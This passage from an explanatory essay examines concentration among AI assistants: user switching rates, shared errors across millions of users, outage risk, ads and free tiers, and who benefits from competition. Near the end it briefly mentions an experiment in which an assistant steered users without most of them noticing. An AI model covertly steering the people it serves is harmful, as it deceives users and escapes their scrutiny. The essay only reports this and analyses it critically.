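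Surveys show that users move between assistants a good deal. In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant, and 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. That is far above Apptopia's 14%, which came from a stricter count. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users and found that most kept two or three assistants. Fourteen had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. These numbers are small, and the respondents seem unusually interested in AI, since a quarter of them used DeepSeek, compared with a tenth of Zou's sample.

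Some people may stay with their assistant because they know little about the alternatives, a problem that better export tools wouldn't solve. Among people in Zou's survey who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. People who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it, which would produce the same gap. But when researchers paid randomly chosen people to use Bing, many had a better opinion of it afterwards, so experience probably explains some of the gap for Claude too.

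### The same answers and the same errors

If one assistant answers most of a country's questions, its mistakes reach most of the country. Suppose 100 million people ask whether two common medicines are safe together, and each assistant has a 1% chance of getting that question wrong. With a single assistant, there is a 1% chance that all 100 million get the wrong answer. With four assistants of equal size that make mistakes independently, there is about a 4% chance that at least 25 million do, but only one chance in 100 million that everyone does. On average, a million people are misled in either case, but with four assistants it is far less likely that everyone is wrong at once, and more likely that someone is in a position to notice the mistake.

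Some people check one assistant against another. A participant in *One Is Not Enough* pasted ChatGPT's answers into Gemini, asked for supporting evidence and took the result back to ChatGPT. This works only if the second assistant can give a different answer from the first, and assistants are not fully independent. They are trained on much of the same text from the web, and Apple is basing its models on Gemini, so asking Siri to check Gemini may add little. The index treats assistants from different companies as separate even when both rely on the same firm's model.

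One advantage of a single assistant is that its maker can correct an error for everyone at once. Nobody has yet shown that an assistant's mistake, repeated to many users, caused harm on a national scale, or measured whether people's views are growing more alike because they consult the same assistant.

### When the service fails

Depending on one service matters most when it stops working. An assistant that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about three and a half hours a month. Two assistants with the same record and unrelated faults would be down at the same time for only about a minute a month, so someone with accounts at both would rarely be without an assistant. But the faults may be related, because firms can rent computers from the same cloud provider, and an outage at one firm could overload a rival if millions of people switched to it at once.

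An outage is mostly an inconvenience for people who use an assistant for conversation, and many people already know a second one. It would be more serious for someone whose agent is watching for a cancelled flight. They may not find out that the agent has stopped, and a second agent can't take over without access to the same accounts. Firms also end services on purpose, as OpenAI did with Sora and Atlas, and a person who has arranged their work around one has to start again.

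### Why the worry may be overdone

People who aren't worried about concentration can point out that large firms are giving away very good products. Muse is free for most uses, and ChatGPT's free plan reaches far more people than its paid ones. Evans says OpenAI's ads are meant to do more than cover the cost of users who don't pay. They could also let the company give everyone its most powerful and expensive models. A person who can't afford $20 a month may well prefer a strong assistant with ads to a weak one without them, and a smaller company with less advertising to sell could not offer the same thing.

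Evans defines power as the ability to make people do something they don't want to do. Microsoft had it with Windows, but he doubts that OpenAI does, and users' behaviour since then supports his view. Claude won a tenth of the worldwide audience without owning a platform. Huang puts its American share at nearly 14% in May 2026, up from 4.4% a year earlier. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads, so anyone who objects to ads in ChatGPT has a well-known alternative. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War led to a wave of uninstalls, and a firm caught steering its users could also lose many of them quickly.

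That protection depends on people finding out. The military agreement was front-page news, but most people in the book experiment did not notice the steering. Researchers can test a public assistant from outside, but they can't see the instructions it runs on, and answers that draw on the assistant's memory of a user are hard for anyone else to reproduce.

The people who switch may also differ from those who stay. In Zou's survey, people who mainly use Claude average 33 years old, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini, and more of them have high incomes than Gemini's users do. About a third of the people who use Claude pay for it, compared with 18% for Gemini. Competition seems to work well for people who follow AI closely and can afford a subscription, but less well for a 70-year-old who uses whatever assistant opens on their phone. That person is also less likely to know what the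 company does with their questions.
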